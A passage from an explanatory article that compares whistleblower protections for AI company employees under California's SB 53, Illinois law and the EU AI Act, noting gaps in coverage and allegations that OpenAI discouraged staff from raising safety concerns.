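SB 53 now forbids some of what OpenAI did. A developer may not use a contract or policy to stop a "covered employee" from reporting certain dangers to the attorney general, a federal authority, or a suitable person inside the company, and it may not retaliate against the employee for reporting them. These protections apply if the employee has reasonable cause to believe that the company's activities pose a specific and substantial danger because of a catastrophic risk, or that the company has violated SB 53.

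An employee who suffers retaliation can sue. If they show that their report probably contributed to the company's action against them, the company must prove by clear and convincing evidence that it would have taken the same action without the report. Large developers must also provide an anonymous way to report concerns internally, give the person who reported monthly updates, and show the reports to directors and officers every quarter. They don't have to show a report to a director or officer accused in it.

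The main gap is that the protection covers only employees responsible for assessing, managing or addressing the risk of critical safety incidents. An engineer who works on something else and comes across a danger may not qualify. In the earlier example, if only 20 of the 200 employees had this protection and the others were too afraid to speak, the chance that anyone would come forward would again be about 18%. California's general whistleblower law protects other employees who report violations of the law, but a dangerous practice may be legal.

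SB 53 also does not protect people for talking to journalists, as the insiders did when they told Reuters what OpenAI had known about the German wiki. It might not have protected them for reporting the episode to the attorney general either. If the episode did not meet the law's definition of an incident, an employee would have needed some other reason to believe that it showed a catastrophic risk or a violation to be protected.

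From January 2027, Illinois will protect the same narrow group of employees and also let them report to its emergency management agency. But its act sets no penalty for retaliation and gives employees no new right to sue, so they would have to rely on the state's general Whistleblower Act. The RAISE Act has no whistleblower section.

EU law is broader. Article 87 of the AI Act extends the EU's whistleblower directive to people who report violations of the act. The directive covers contractors and former employees as well as current staff. In some circumstances it also protects people who go public, for example when the authorities have failed to act on a report. It applies only to breaches of the law, so it would not necessarily protect someone who warned of a danger that broke no law.

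A company can fill many of these gaps by promising not to retaliate against any employee, former employee or contractor who raises a serious safety concern. Transformer argued in 2025 that such guarantees would make companies' other claims more credible, because deception would be more likely to be exposed. OpenAI has published a policy on how staff can raise concerns, but California alleges that the company discouraged employees from speaking up about safety. OpenAI has denied that its lawyers pressured staff to keep quiet about the wiki.
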